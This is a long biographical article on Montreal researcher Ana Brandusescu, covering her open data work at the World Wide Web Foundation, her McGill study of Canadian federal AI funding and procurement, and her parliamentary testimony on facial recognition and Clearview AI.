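# Ana Brandusescu: from open data research to the study of AI governance in Canada

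## Mapping, open data and the World Wide Web Foundation, to 2019

Ana Brandusescu is a Montreal researcher and policy analyst who studies how governments fund, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). She is best known for a report on public AI funding in Canada, which she wrote during an appointment at McGill University from 2019 to 2021. She has also testified to Canadian parliamentary committees on the country's proposed AI law and on facial recognition, according to the Balsillie School's profile *Ana Brandusescu*. Earlier, she worked in maps and open data and spent two periods at the World Wide Web Foundation. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, set up the foundation in 2009 to promote an open web as a public good.

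Brandusescu studied geography and economics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia and then took a master's in geography at McGill, according to McGill University's directory page *Ana Brandusescu*. Eco-Business' biography *Ana Brandusescu*, which dates from her Web Foundation years, lists early projects on open data for agriculture and nutrition, maps of trauma injuries in South Africa and open-source tools for informal communities in India. It also lists participatory mapping, in which residents help to make the map, in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The project she wrote up at length was in Canada.

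### Crowdmapping in Montreal and Vancouver

In crowdmapping, people send in reports tied to a place and software puts them on a shared online map. The best-known tool, Ushahidi, became widely known after the Haiti earthquake of 2010. For her master's thesis, *Community Development Crowdmapped and Texted* (2014), Brandusescu tested Crowdmap, a simpler hosted version of Ushahidi, on long-term issues such as housing, green space and what residents value in a neighbourhood.

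Brandusescu built five applications for four communities: one at McGill, two in Lachine, Montreal, and one each in Acadia Park and Grandview-Woodland in Vancouver. Each needed an online map, telephone hardware to receive text messages, and software to pass the texts to the map. She then explained the idea at community meetings with storyboards, handed out multilingual posters, and worked out locations for the incoming messages. The five applications received 254 messages in total, unevenly spread. She attributed this partly to technical problems and partly to how organisations and residents already preferred to communicate.

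The published version appeared in the journal *Convergence* in 2015. Its co-authors were Renée Sieber, the McGill geographer who later supervised Brandusescu's doctorate, and Sylvie Jochems of the Université du Québec à Montréal; McGill University's *Our story of repurposing Crowdmap in Convergence* gives the full citation. The article covers three of the cases. Bush recounts in *Spotlight on Recent Publications* that the Vancouver groups faced something close to a crisis, with rezoning and the loss of social housing, while the Montreal organisers wanted a long-term record of community assets. The three researchers reported mixed results on the real cost of a supposedly free tool, and they warned that hype about crisis mapping obscures who has power over a map. The cases show how much labour "free" software can require of a small community group, but there are only three and the researchers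 helped to run them, so they cannot show how crowdmapping performs in general.

Sieber and Brandusescu later re-examined the same five applications in *Disparity, Instability, and Power in the Crowdmapping Ecosystem*. They identified what the communities depended on but could not control: modems, phone plans, Google's base maps, volunteer programmers and philanthropic funders.

### Open data and open contracting

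Open data is data that anyone may access, use and share, published in a machine-readable form under an open licence. A budget that a ministry posts as a scanned PDF is public but not open data, because people have to retype the figures before they can sort or add them up. Open contracting applies this idea to public purchasing. A government publishes structured information on each contract, from planning and tender to award and delivery, so that a journalist or a losing bidder can see who won, at what price, and what happened afterwards.

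For this to work across borders, governments have to record contracts in the same way. In January 2014, the Open Contracting Partnership (2014) announced that the Web Foundation would lead the technical work on a common format, the Open Contracting Data Standard. Aptivate (2014), which worked on the draft, described comparing 38 existing datasets to see what governments already published, then combining the results with research on what users wanted. The Foundation launched the standard on 17 November 2014 and named Canada among the countries at the forefront (Web Foundation, *World’s First Open Contracting Data Standard Launched*, 2014).

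Brandusescu's biographies say that she helped develop the standard, but do not specify what she did. They also do not date her two periods at the Foundation, though her work indicates roughly when they were. The first was almost certainly in or around 2014, the year she also submitted her thesis. The second had begun by July 2018, when the Foundation published a report of hers, and probably by 2017, because two biographies from her time there list different amounts of research experience, seven years in the Eco-Business biography and eight in Small Cities' *Ana Brandusescu*. It had ended by October 2019, when she was giving talks as a professor of practice at McGill, according to the university's profile *Ana Brandusescu*.

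The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, helped pay for the contracting standard and much of the Foundation's other open data work. Sieber and Brandusescu cited the firm in their later crowdmapping paper as an example of technology money that steers nonprofits towards technological solutions.

### How the Open Data Barometer scores a government

The main product of her second period was the Open Data Barometer, in which the Foundation scored and compared governments on open data policy, publication and impact. The Web Foundation's *Open Data Barometer 4th edition Research Handbook* (2016) sets out the procedure. A lead researcher for each country searches for evidence, consults people who know the field, and scores the national government. The Barometer's managers check the scores and send weak answers back. Outside reviewers then examine the answers, and the government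 may fill in a self-assessment. The managers decide which of the resulting objections the researcher must address.

Questions on policy and impact are scored from 0 to 10, with written thresholds. For example, one question asks whether a country has an active, well-resourced open data initiative. Any explicit commitment lifts the score above 0. A score above 3 requires a national data catalogue, and a score above 5 requires a small initiative with some backing from senior leaders. A score above 8 requires a programme across departments, with its own staff and budget and the support of a senior figure such as a cabinet minister. The Foundation told researchers that a 10 should be very rare. They must justify every score in writing, cite sources and state how confident they are.

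The survey covers fifteen kinds of data, including public contracting, and uses a checklist of ten yes/no questions to assess datasets. Suppose, for example, that a procurement portal posts a spreadsheet of awarded contracts every month, free of charge, but gives no terms for reuse.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data exist? | Yes | Paper records would be enough |
| Is it online from government? | Yes | The portal lists awards; calls for bids alone would not count |
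| Is it machine-readable? | Yes | Spreadsheets qualify, PDFs and web pages do not |
| Is it available as a whole? | Yes | One page links to all the monthly files |
| Is it free? | Yes | There is no charge |
| Does it have an open licence? | No | Without a clear statement, users cannot know what they may do |
| Is it up to date? | Yes | The suggested minimum for contracts is monthly |
| Is it regularly updated? | Yes | The portal has a steady record of monthly files |
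| Is it easy to find? | Yes | A degree-educated internet user could manage it |
| Does it identify key elements? | Yes | Each contract and supplier has a consistent code |

The portal earns nine yeses, and its data is still not open, since nobody has permission to reuse it.

The Web Foundation's *Open Data Barometer 4th Edition* (2017) covered 1,725 datasets, fifteen for each of 115 countries and jurisdictions, and found about 7% of them fully open. Some 53% were machine-readable, but only 26% had an open licence. Adding an open licence to the datasets that already met every other test would have more than doubled the open share, to 15%. Canada ranked second to the United Kingdom, and the Foundation named restrictive licences as one of the main reasons Canada did not rank first. A rival survey, the Global Open Data Index, found 10% of 1,410 datasets open, according to GIJN's *FOIA This! The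 Depressing State of Open Data*.

### The 2018 Leaders Edition

Brandusescu and Carlos Iglesias, the Barometer's lead researcher, were lead authors on the next edition, which the Foundation launched on 20 September 2018. They cut its coverage to 30 governments that had publicly committed to open data, either by adopting the Open Data Charter, an international set of principles, or by signing up to the G20's principles on open data against corruption. They wanted to see whether the governments that had promised most were keeping their promises.

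The Web Foundation's *Open Data Barometer* (2018) ranked Canada and the United Kingdom joint first, with 76 points out of 100. Since the first edition, Canada had gained 18 points and the United Kingdom had lost 4. The United States had fallen 11 points to 64, while Mexico had risen 33 points to 69. Sierra Leone came last with 22. Only 13 of the 30 governments scored above 50. Brandusescu and Iglesias concluded that most governments still treated open data as a side project, that policies lagged behind the initiatives they were supposed to govern, and that cooperation with civil society had stalled.

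Across the 30 governments, 19% of datasets were open, up from 7%, but Brandusescu and Iglesias attributed most of the increase to the removal of weaker performers from the sample. Contract data was open in eight of the 30 governments (27%), which was better than average. Earlier editions gave the top country 100 and scored the rest against it, whereas the 2018 edition used absolute scores, so Canada's drop from 90 in 2017 to 76 in 2018 does not mean that it got worse. The Foundation recalculated the older scores to allow a fair comparison.

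Written thresholds reduce the weaknesses of expert scoring but do not remove them, and the impact scores are the least reliable. Under the 2016 rules, two credible media or online reports of an effect, such as open data making government more efficient, were enough for a score of 5. The Foundation admitted that such a survey could not prove cause and effect, and it used published claims as a proxy. Impact still has a large effect on the totals, which in the 2018 table match the simple average of the scores for readiness, implementation and impact. Mexico and the United States tied on readiness at 79, and the United States led on implementation by 76 to 67, but Mexico finished ahead because it led on impact by 62 to 37.

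Independence is another weak point. *Open Data Barometer* (Brandusescu and Iglesias, 2018) lists both authors among the thirteen main researchers in its acknowledgements, and Iglesias also coordinated the research, updated the method and carried out the review. Twenty governments took part in the self-assessment, including all of the first fourteen in the score table. Perhaps governments with capable open data offices both score well and answer questionnaires. Those offices may also have pointed researchers to evidence they would otherwise have missed, in which case the ten governments that did not take part, including Sierra Leone, lost points by not responding. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

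### Who benefits, and who is in the room

The Barometer mainly measures what governments publish. Two months before the Leaders Edition, Brandusescu and Nwakanma (2018) published *Is open data working for women in Africa?*, which looked at who is able to use the data. They worked with researchers in Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, sent a questionnaire to experts in other African countries, and concluded that open data was largely not working for women in Africa. Of 375 datasets examined for the Barometer in sub-Saharan Africa, 373 were closed. Barometer researchers had also noted whether certain datasets broke their figures down by sex, although this was not one of the ten checklist points. Across 28 African countries, 23 education datasets did so, but only 10 crime datasets.

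Brandusescu and Nwakanma thought that publishing more data would not be enough. One gigabyte of mobile data cost on average 18% of monthly income across Africa, and a larger share for women, who earn less. Unpaid work at home left women little time to learn data skills, and men led most of the organisations that used open data. Brandusescu and Nwakanma argued that access to data follows the distribution of power in society, so data that is formally open to everyone mostly serves people who already have money, time and connections. Their evidence came from professionals in data and gender rather than a survey of women at large, so it is better for identifying obstacles than for measuring them. They did find exceptions, such as an independent directory of professional women in Côte d'Ivoire that had grown into a government programme with more than 14,000 entries by the end of 2017.

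In August 2018 she and two colleagues at the Foundation took up the same subject more broadly in *Advancing Women's Rights Online* (Sambuli, Brandusescu and Brudvig, 2018), which treated the digital gender divide as a problem of policy, access and data together. Partner organisations in the Foundation's Women's Rights Online network contributed to the paper. Her work soon extended to AI. The Balsillie School credits her with co-writing a critique of AI in gender-based discrimination for the United Nations' first global report on gender and technology. The report is probably the EQUALS Research Group's *Taking Stock* (2019), a study led by the United Nations University. It came out in March and includes expert case studies, some of them on AI.

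Two publications from 2020 grew out of this period, although she had moved to McGill by then. *Situating Open Data* (Lämmerhirt, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2020) collects ten peer-reviewed papers from a research symposium held in Buenos Aires in September 2018, five days after the launch of the Leaders Edition. Brandusescu was one of its four editors and wrote none of the chapters. The introduction amounts to a criticism of the kind of research the Barometer represents. It proposes that researchers spend less effort on the benefits of open data programmes and more on examining the premise behind them, by asking who gains from the data, how, and who loses as a result. The chapters are more varied. One puts Paraguay's procurement data to practical use, showing that the state took about 55 days on average to pay an invoice and that late payments had added up to 81 million dollars between 2011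 and 2017.

The other publication is a short essay on the people who write data standards, work that Brandusescu had briefly done herself. In *Open data standards design behind closed doors?*, Brandusescu, Canares and Fumega (2020) argued that a standard is a political document that specialists draft as if it were a technical one. They wrote that the designers were still mostly white men from the global North, and that participants with money or an influential organisation behind them were heard, while others risked being included only for appearances. They proposed that designers involve a range of people from the start, plan for countries with different laws and budgets, and state openly who decides what. To show why planning for different laws matters, they cited a standard for recording femicides in Latin America, where legal frameworks differ between countries. They based the essay on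 their own experience and gave no count of who attended which workshop.

*Increasing inclusion around open standards for data* (2020) is a reply by a contributor to the Open Data Institute's guidebook on standards, who agreed with most of the essay and conceded that the guidebook had given inclusion too little prominence. The contributor objected that the essay treated all standards alike, and argued that efforts to include more voices should go first to standards that can hurt someone, because a bad system for classifying people or their health does far more harm than a clumsy file format. This order of priority is sensible, but the contracting standard that Brandusescu had worked on is hard to place in it. The standard is both a file format and a list of the documents a government ought to publish at each stage of a deal, so whoever drafts it helps to decide what the public can check.

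## The McGill study of federal AI funding, 2019 to 2021

From 2019 to 2021, Brandusescu was McConnell Professor of Practice at McGill's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Montreal (CIRM). The McConnell Foundation, a Montreal charity, supports this fixed-term post for practitioners rather than career academics. McGill's profile also lists a concurrent fellowship at OpenNorth, a Montreal nonprofit that works with governments on data and technology. At OpenNorth, she led staff seminars on technology, politics and power, contributed to policy reports, and developed a webinar on AI for Canadian municipalities.

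Her main project at CIRM was a study of public money for AI. In a project description for the A+ Alliance, a feminist network concerned with algorithms, she wrote that there had been little research on how Canada funds AI, and that community organisations and policymakers could use her results to press for more openness. The study came out in March 2021 as *Artificial intelligence policy and funding in Canada*, and in French as *Politique et financement de l’intelligence artificielle au Canada* (Brandusescu, 2021). It has four findings:

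- Public investment in AI mainly benefits the private sector.
- Canada has a federal AI policy but no AI strategy for government as a whole.
- Companies linked to human rights abuses can pre-qualify to sell AI to the federal government.
- Concentrated power gives an advantage to a handful of universities, nonprofits, start-ups and large technology companies.

### What counted as AI

The federal government funds organisations through grants, which carry no performance conditions; contributions, which carry such conditions and allow the government to audit how the money is spent; and contracts, which pay for goods or services. Canada publishes records of all three on its open data portal, but Brandusescu had to identify the ones that concerned AI herself. She searched for the English terms "artificial intelligence", "AI", "ADM" (automated decision-making), "machine learning" and "deep learning",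 then removed duplicates. This left 1,322 grants and contributions from September 2007 to June 2020, worth $1.108 billion, and 93 contracts worth $15 million.

A keyword search can both overcount and undercount AI funding. If a project description mentions AI once, the whole award counts as AI funding, and several of Brandusescu's interviewees told her that applicants use the AI label because it helps them get money. The search also misses AI work described in other words. For example, the data company Palantir had a contract of about $1 million with the Department of National Defence. The department filed it under IT and telecommunications consultants, so Brandusescu could find it only by searching for the company's name.

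To get around this, she also collected every contract held by the 89 companies and other organisations that the government had pre-qualified to sell it AI. Sixty-three of these organisations had held federal contracts, worth $26.5 billion since 2002. But this figure includes everything they sold to the government, much of it ordinary IT and consulting. The amount spent on AI contracts is between $15 million and $26.5 billion, a range too wide to be much use. The largest entry, IBM Canada, is also listed at $2.3 billion in the report's main text but $12.3 billion in its appendix.

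In a separate dataset, Brandusescu and Elissa Kayal, who coordinated the professor of practice programme, listed 710 organisations that research, fund, build or buy AI in Canada. In 2019, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that promotes industry, had counted more than 800 AI start-ups, 60 public research laboratories, 75 incubators and accelerators, and 60 investor groups, without giving further detail. Brandusescu and Kayal used company registers, industry directories, the government's supplier list and interviews, and published their list in July 2020 under an open licence. It gives each organisation's name, type, sector and locations, but no funding amounts.

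Between March and June 2020, Brandusescu also held 53 interviews with officials, lawyers, industry analysts, academics and human rights advocates. She began with people she knew and asked them to suggest others. This is a reasonable way to explore a new subject, but it cannot show how common a view is in the field.

### Who received the money

For-profit organisations received $795 million of the $1.108 billion, or 72%. Nonprofits and charities received 16% and universities 13%. Brandusescu argued that funding universities also helps industry, because universities do research companies can use and train the staff companies hire. The National Research Council made 847 of the 1,322 awards, but ISED made the largest. Her appendix lists the ten biggest recipients of contributions.

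| Recipient | Millions of dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 229.8 | Supercluster for AI in supply chains |
| AbCellera | 175.6 | COVID-19 antibody treatments and a production facility |
| Digital Technology Supercluster | 152.8 | Supercluster for data, cloud computing, augmented reality and machine learning |
| CAE | 150.0 | New digital technology for training platforms |
| North | 48.0 | Smart glasses |
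| University of Toronto | 35.0 | Research on start-ups, and AI adoption by industry |
| Université de Montréal | 28.1 | Research on deep learning and optimisation |
| Element AI | 20.0 | AI tools for business decisions |
| MindBridge Analytics | 14.5 | AI software |
| University of British Columbia | 8.0 | A robotic platform for discovering materials |

Together they received about $860 million, which is 84% of the $1.02 billion in contributions, or 78% of grants and contributions combined. North's total consists of two entries of $24 million with similar descriptions, which may be the same award recorded twice. Correcting this would change the overall picture little. The four largest awards matter far more, and all four are doubtful as measures of AI funding or of who ended up with it.

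AbCellera, a Vancouver biotechnology company, received its contribution to discover antibody treatments for COVID-19 and to build a facility for making them. The project description in Brandusescu's appendix does not mention AI. CAE, a Montreal maker of flight simulators, received $150 million to modernise its training platforms using several technologies, including AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and virtual reality. Both companies may well have used AI, but the search counted the full amount of both contributions as AI funding.

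Scale AI and the Digital Technology Supercluster are intermediaries in a $950 million federal programme that supports five "superclusters". These industry-led nonprofits choose projects and share the cost with the companies and universities that carry them out. Brandusescu described the $950 million as money for AI-related research, although one of the five clusters is for plant protein and another is for ocean industries. Scale AI's funding was therefore meant for other organisations, which her data does not identify.

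Without these four awards, about $400 million remains, of which the other six recipients in the table received $154 million, or 38%. Funding is still concentrated, but much less so. The same four awards also explain most of Brandusescu's regional results. She found that Quebec received $472 million, British Columbia $362 million and Ontario $196 million, while the three northern territories received nothing. Scale AI and CAE account for about 80% of Quebec's total, and AbCellera and the Digital Technology Supercluster for about 90% of British Columbia's, so Ontario would rank first without them.

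The search also seems to have missed the best-known federal AI programme. In 2017, the government gave $125 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, to run the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. CIFAR is not in the table, though this sum would have put it fifth. Brandusescu must also have counted Scale AI, a nonprofit, as a for-profit organisation, because it alone received more than the total she recorded for all nonprofits. Moving Scale AI to the nonprofit column and adding CIFAR's $125 million there lowers the for-profit share from 72% to about 46%.

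CIRM presented her figure of $1.2 billion in announced funding for Quebec as additional to the federal contributions, but the figure counts the federal contributions to Scale AI and Element AI a second time. It also includes a $137.5 million investment round in Element AI in which Intel and Microsoft took part, because Brandusescu could not find out how much of that money was public.

### What the recipients did with it

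Companies may still be the main beneficiaries, since the superclusters pass much of their funding on to businesses. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers the strategy's second phase, for which the government budgeted $443.8 million from 2021 to 2031. Some of this went through the superclusters, by then renamed Global Innovation Clusters. Businesses made up 63% of the participants in the clusters' projects (48% were small firms, 5% medium-sized and 10% large). These figures count organisations rather than dollars and concern later funding than Brandusescu studied, but they support her view that public AI money largely serves the private sector. They also suggest that the money reaches more small companies than her table implies.

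The evaluation is favourable about what the money achieved. The number of CIFAR-funded research chairs rose to 129 by 2023–24. In a survey of organisations in cluster projects, 87% said they had developed new or improved AI products, processes or services, and 38% said they would not have gone ahead without the funding. The job results were less impressive. Project reports forecast 562 new jobs by 2025–26, but the survey suggested only about 162 had been created so far.

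Most of this evidence comes from the people and organisations that received the funding, and from an evaluation branch inside the department that runs the strategy. It is good evidence that the funding helped its recipients. Brandusescu asked what everyone else got in return, and the evaluation contains less evidence on that. When the evaluators asked the research chairs who might benefit from their work, 83% named the private sector and 63% named public and semi-public institutions.

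Brandusescu also argued, based on interviews and examples, that industry has too much influence over policy. In early 2020, for instance, the federal Privacy Commissioner held only two in-person events for a public consultation on AI. StradigiAI hosted both in Montreal, and the company required visitors to its building to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This example does not show that companies changed the outcome of the consultation.

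### A research strategy and rules for departments

In 2017, Canada became the first country to adopt a national AI strategy, the Pan-Canadian strategy. It funded research chairs, training and three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Facebook and the foundation of the Royal Bank of Canada separately gave CIFAR smaller sums for AI research. Brandusescu pointed out that the strategy was for research and left open how government itself should use AI. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for departments, set federal policy on that question as part of a general plan for information technology.

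The Secretariat's main rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, applies to systems that federal departments have built or bought since 1 April 2020. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that at the time had 48 questions about risk and 33 about ways to reduce it. The answers determine the system's risk grade, which sets which of the Directive's requirements apply. Michael Karlin, one of the official architects of the assessment, told Brandusescu that it was also meant to create a public record of what departments had automated and why. He thought this openness would probably be enough to stop them from cutting corners.

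Brandusescu was less confident. The Directive does not bind provinces, cities or private companies. As an example of this gap, she cited risk-assessment software that Quebec's health ministry required child protection workers to use. According to the news report she relied on, the software played a role in a toddler's death after it wrongly indicated that no further intervention was needed. Several of her interviewees also feared that the Directive's assessment would become a rubber stamp. Petra Molnar, a lawyer who works on refugee rights, questioned what it could achieve without meaningful oversight or a way for people to get redress.

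Her finding that Canada lacked a government-wide strategy has held up well. Four years later, ISED reported that coordination among the strategy's own programmes was mostly informal, and that the people it interviewed saw the lack of central coordination as a major gap. The government has since published a new plan, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. According to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, the plan includes more money for several existing programmes and promises new privacy legislation later.

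### Palantir and the AI Source List

The AI Source List is the federal government's list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, which lets departments buy from them more quickly. Public Services and Procurement Canada and the Treasury Board Secretariat set it up, and the first results came out in January 2019. Listed suppliers are not guaranteed a contract, and departments do not have to use the list. In November 2020 it had 89 suppliers, about a third of them headquartered abroad.

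Brandusescu objected that the government did not exclude companies accused of human rights abuses. The only example she names from the list is Palantir. She relies on a September 2020 briefing by Amnesty International USA on two systems, ICM and FALCON, that Palantir supplied to the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. Amnesty said that the systems helped ICE identify and track migrants and asylum seekers for arrests and workplace raids, and that there was a high risk that Palantir had contributed to human rights violations. The allegation is serious and comes from a credible organisation, but it is not a court ruling and concerns Palantir's work in the United States.

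Palantir was also one of the 45 suppliers (51%) that had made a voluntary commitment to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Element AI, which publicly promoted responsible AI, had not made one. Ashley Casovan, another architect of the assessment, told Brandusescu that a company could apply through its Canadian branch and promise to meet the requirements in Canada, whatever it did elsewhere. The assessment examines a particular system in a particular use, not a supplier's past conduct, so a commitment to it reveals very little about the company. Excluding suppliers like Palantir would require a separate procurement rule. In 2025, Brandusescu called on the government to remove Palantir from the list.

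Elsewhere in the report, Brandusescu gives AggregateIQ, of British Columbia, as an example of a harmful start-up that had received federal money. She writes that it helped Cambridge Analytica interfere in Nigeria's 2007 election. The headline of the newspaper article she cites names Cambridge Analytica's parent company instead, so the example is weaker than the one about Palantir.

### Reception

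The main press coverage came from The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Hemmadi (2021), in *Federal funding for Canada’s big AI push flows to small group*, reported the funding shares and noted that giving most of the money to companies fit the government's aim of growing the economy and creating jobs. Brandusescu told him that companies with significant public funding should publish annual reports or quarterly budgets, without revealing trade secrets. She also wanted the money spread more widely, so that Canada would lose less when foreign companies bought its start-ups, as happened to North and Element AI in 2020.

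Hemmadi asked ISED whether its AI funding came with ethical requirements, and the department did not answer directly. Elissa Strome, who ran the Pan-Canadian strategy at CIFAR, defended the concentration on three cities by saying that Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto already had a long history of AI research and that some of the research chairs worked elsewhere. That history is a good reason to put the three institutes there, but it does not address Brandusescu's main concern, which was the balance between companies, universities and the public.

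CIRM and the McConnell Foundation held a public discussion of the report on 18 March. According to McGill University's *Seminar*, the topic was how civil society could hold the government to account for the AI it funds and buys. The moderator and all four panellists had contributed to the report as interviewees, reviewers or editors, so the event was a weak test of its findings.

### The industrial strategy brief

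In September 2021, Brandusescu was a guest author of a policy brief from the Information and Communications Technology Council (ICTC), a nonprofit that researches the digital economy. She had advised the council on an earlier study through her work at OpenNorth. *Maximizing Strengths and Spearheading Opportunity* (Brandusescu, Cutean and colleagues, 2021) proposed an industrial strategy that would help turn Canadian AI research into products, keep the intellectual property under Canadian ownership, train more skilled workers and promote responsible AI. Leck (2021) covered the brief for the trade press in *Canada needs an industrial strategy for AI that prioritizes IP ownership*.

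Parts of the brief fit her report closely. It recommends a central unit to plan AI policy across government, which would address the lack of a strategy. Its evidence on foreign takeovers is also better than her two examples. Of 209 Canadian AI start-ups that had been sold, gone public or closed, about half had been bought, and just under 60% of the buyers were foreign. Brandusescu and colleagues wanted the government to judge its programmes by their effects on inequality and well-being as well as on jobs and economic growth. They also wrote that some systems, such as facial recognition and emotion recognition, should not be built or bought.

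The brief's overall aim is harder to reconcile with her criticism of public money for private companies. It welcomes the $185 million that the 2021 federal budget set aside for commercialising AI, and treats public procurement, including the AI Source List, as a way to help start-ups grow. The two positions are compatible if she objects to the lack of public conditions on the money rather than to business support as such, as her remarks to Hemmadi suggest. But the brief is firmer about Canadian ownership than about openness. It recommends that funding programmes include intellectual property in their eligibility rules, and makes no comparable proposal for companies to report publicly on how they used the money. The brief had six authors, four of them ICTC staff, and does not identify who wrote which part, so it is a less reliable guide to Brandusescu's own views than the report she wrote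 alone.

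## Doctoral research with Renée Sieber and evidence to Parliament, 2020 to 2025

While working on the funding study, Brandusescu resumed her collaboration with Renée Sieber, her co-author on the crowdmapping papers. Sieber studies how the public takes part in mapping and in decisions about technology. Researchers in her field often ask whether residents who help map their neighbourhood gain any say over what the city builds there, and she and Brandusescu began asking the same question about AI.

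Sieber also supervises Brandusescu's doctorate, which examines how political power and privatization shape AI governance at different levels of government. According to McGill University, Brandusescu considers both factors missing from existing models. She has won doctoral scholarships from the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) and its Quebec counterpart, the Fonds de recherche du Québec. She appears to have received the federal scholarship in 2021, based on its award number. The Balsillie School, where she was a visiting scholar in 2024–25, described her as a PhD candidate, and McGill still listed her as a doctoral student in April 2026.

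### AI for the Rest of Us

Sieber and Brandusescu lead a project called AI for the Rest of Us, funded by an SSHRC Insight Development Grant. They want to develop a new way for the public to take part when governments automate decisions. According to McGill University, their partners included six academics in fields from urban planning to computer science and five people from civil society, among them the technology critic Bianca Wylie. On 5 March 2021, Brandusescu ran a workshop on civic empowerment at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The speakers included representatives of two Montreal nonprofits, OpenNorth and the Centre for Community Organizations.

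The pair's largest publication on the subject is *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2025), a literature review that started with more than 3,000 articles and sorted the relevant work into five themes. These were participation as a natural by-product of automating government, AI as the means of participating, participation as something to quantify, participation left to experts who wanted to build public trust, and meaningful participation. The reviewed authors rarely challenged the authority of experts, and they paid more attention to the process of taking part than to whether it changed anything. Although a literature review can identify gaps in research, it cannot establish which methods of participation work.

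In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) were more specific about what makes participation meaningful. They wrote that people should be involved from the development stage, that those with little time or money should receive support (such as pay for members of a citizens' assembly), and that participants should have real influence, including over whether to ban or retire a system. They criticized multistakeholder forums, saying that money often shapes the agendas. Brandusescu had joined one, Canada's Multi-Stakeholder Forum on Open Government, as a civil society member in January 2021. They also wrote that broad participation is cost-effective despite the delays, but their source for this was a fund that supports civil society work on AI.

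### Clearview AI and the free trial

In January 2020, the public learned that police forces were using software from Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than three billion photos from social media and other websites without the consent of the people in them. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software searches the collection for the same face. More than 30 Canadian police departments had used free trials, and Canadian police had run about 3,400 searches from 150 accounts. In February 2021, the federal and three provincial privacy commissioners concluded that the company was conducting mass surveillance.

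*Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (Stevens and Brandusescu, 2021) used the case to identify two weaknesses in Canadian law. Lead author Yuan Stevens is a legal and policy expert on cybersecurity and human rights.

The first weakness was in privacy law. Biometric information, such as the pattern of a face, identifies a person and is very hard to change. The European Union generally prohibits organisations from processing it to identify someone, and has separate rules for the police. Canada's federal Privacy Act did not mention biometric information. Stevens and Brandusescu found only two provinces, Alberta and Prince Edward Island, that recognised it in their privacy laws for government. Quebec required organisations to disclose when they created a biometric database.

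The second weakness was in procurement, where they found three gaps:

- **Uneven rules.** The federal government publishes its contracts above $10,000. Ontario requires its ministries to publish awards from competitive purchases only from $25,000 for goods and $100,000 for services. Half of the police forces that tried Clearview were in Ontario.
- **Low prices.** Clearview cost about $2,000 a year per officer. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had a contract worth $5,000, half the federal threshold.
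- **Free trials.** Clearview offered police 30 to 60 days of free use and advertised this at conferences on child exploitation. A trial involved no contract, so there was nothing to publish.

The number of police forces involved is strong evidence that these gaps mattered. But Stevens and Brandusescu sometimes treated the second and third gaps as one. Shortly after describing the RCMP's contract, they wrote that the public could not see the contract because none had ever existed. The two gaps need different remedies, since a public register of free trials would not have revealed the RCMP's purchase, and a lower threshold for publishing contracts would not have revealed the trials.

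### Testimony on facial recognition

On 21 March 2022, Brandusescu presented these arguments to the House of Commons ethics committee. In her opening statement, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, she said the end goal should be a ban on facial recognition. In the meantime, she wanted the government to disclose free software trials, create a public registry of AI systems, and remove companies linked to human rights abuses, such as Palantir, from its list of AI suppliers. She also asked for improvements to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the federal risk questionnaire. Departments had published three assessments by then, and the only outside organisations they had consulted were companies.

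Two of her supporting points were weak. She said that Clearview had avoided scrutiny because "there was never a contract or procurement process involved", although her essay had described the RCMP's contract. As evidence of bias, she cited a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but it tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that identifies people. Her essay with Stevens had also cited a more relevant US government study of 189 facial recognition algorithms. They summarised it as finding that the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and East Asian people.

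That October, the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics published *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which contains 19 recommendations. All four parties on the committee supported them, according to its chair, Pat Kelly, in *Sixth Report of the Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2022). Three of the recommendations closely match Brandusescu's proposals, and the Government of Canada later replied to each.

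| Brandusescu's proposal | Committee's recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose free software trials | Make them public, subject to national security | A single-use trial is not an acquisition, so there is nothing to report |
| Create a public AI registry | Create one for all algorithmic tools used in Canada, subject to national security | May consider one under the proposed AI law |
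| Involve civil society in impact assessments and monitor systems afterwards | Strengthen the federal directive to require both | Agreed, and planned guidance to encourage consultation and support monitoring |

The committee heard 33 witnesses, so these recommendations were not hers alone, but its report credits her with the idea of disclosing free trials. In its reply, the government did not commit to disclosing such trials. It also had no plans to publish contracts worth less than $10,000, so another purchase like the RCMP's could remain hidden. The committee did not adopt her proposal to remove companies such as Palantir from the supplier list.

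The committee recommended a moratorium, rather than a ban, on the use of facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industry, with exceptions where the Privacy Commissioner had been consulted or a court had given permission. Most witnesses favoured a moratorium. Daniel Therrien, then the Privacy Commissioner, preferred a law that allowed narrow uses, such as investigating serious crimes or finding missing children, and prohibited others. Misidentification, which Brandusescu emphasised in her statement, is a better argument for strict testing than for a permanent ban, because software can become more accurate. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor on the same panel, made a stronger case for lasting limits when she said that even a perfectly accurate system could deepen inequality.

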